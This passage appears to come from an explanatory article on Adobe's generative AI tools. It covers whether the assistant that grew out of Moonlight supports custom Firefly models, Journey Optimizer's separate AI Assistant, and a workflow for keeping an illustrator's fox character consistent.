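Training through the assistant seems less likely, because Adobe has described no skill or tool that prepares a training set or starts the training.

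Adobe Journey Optimizer, which companies use to manage messages to their customers, also has a feature called AI Assistant, which may cause some confusion. An organisation can add its own custom Firefly models to Journey Optimizer, and staff can select one when they create images, according to Adobe's *Create and manage generative models*. Adobe has therefore connected custom models to one assistant, but it has not documented doing so for the assistant that grew out of Moonlight.

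The illustrator can still use both products by generating a picture of Ruskit with the custom model, saving it and uploading it to the assistant for cropping, a product mockup or a set of social media posts. Cropping won't change the fox. A general model might change it if the job involves a new pose or a redrawn background, so it's safer to generate that picture with the custom model first.
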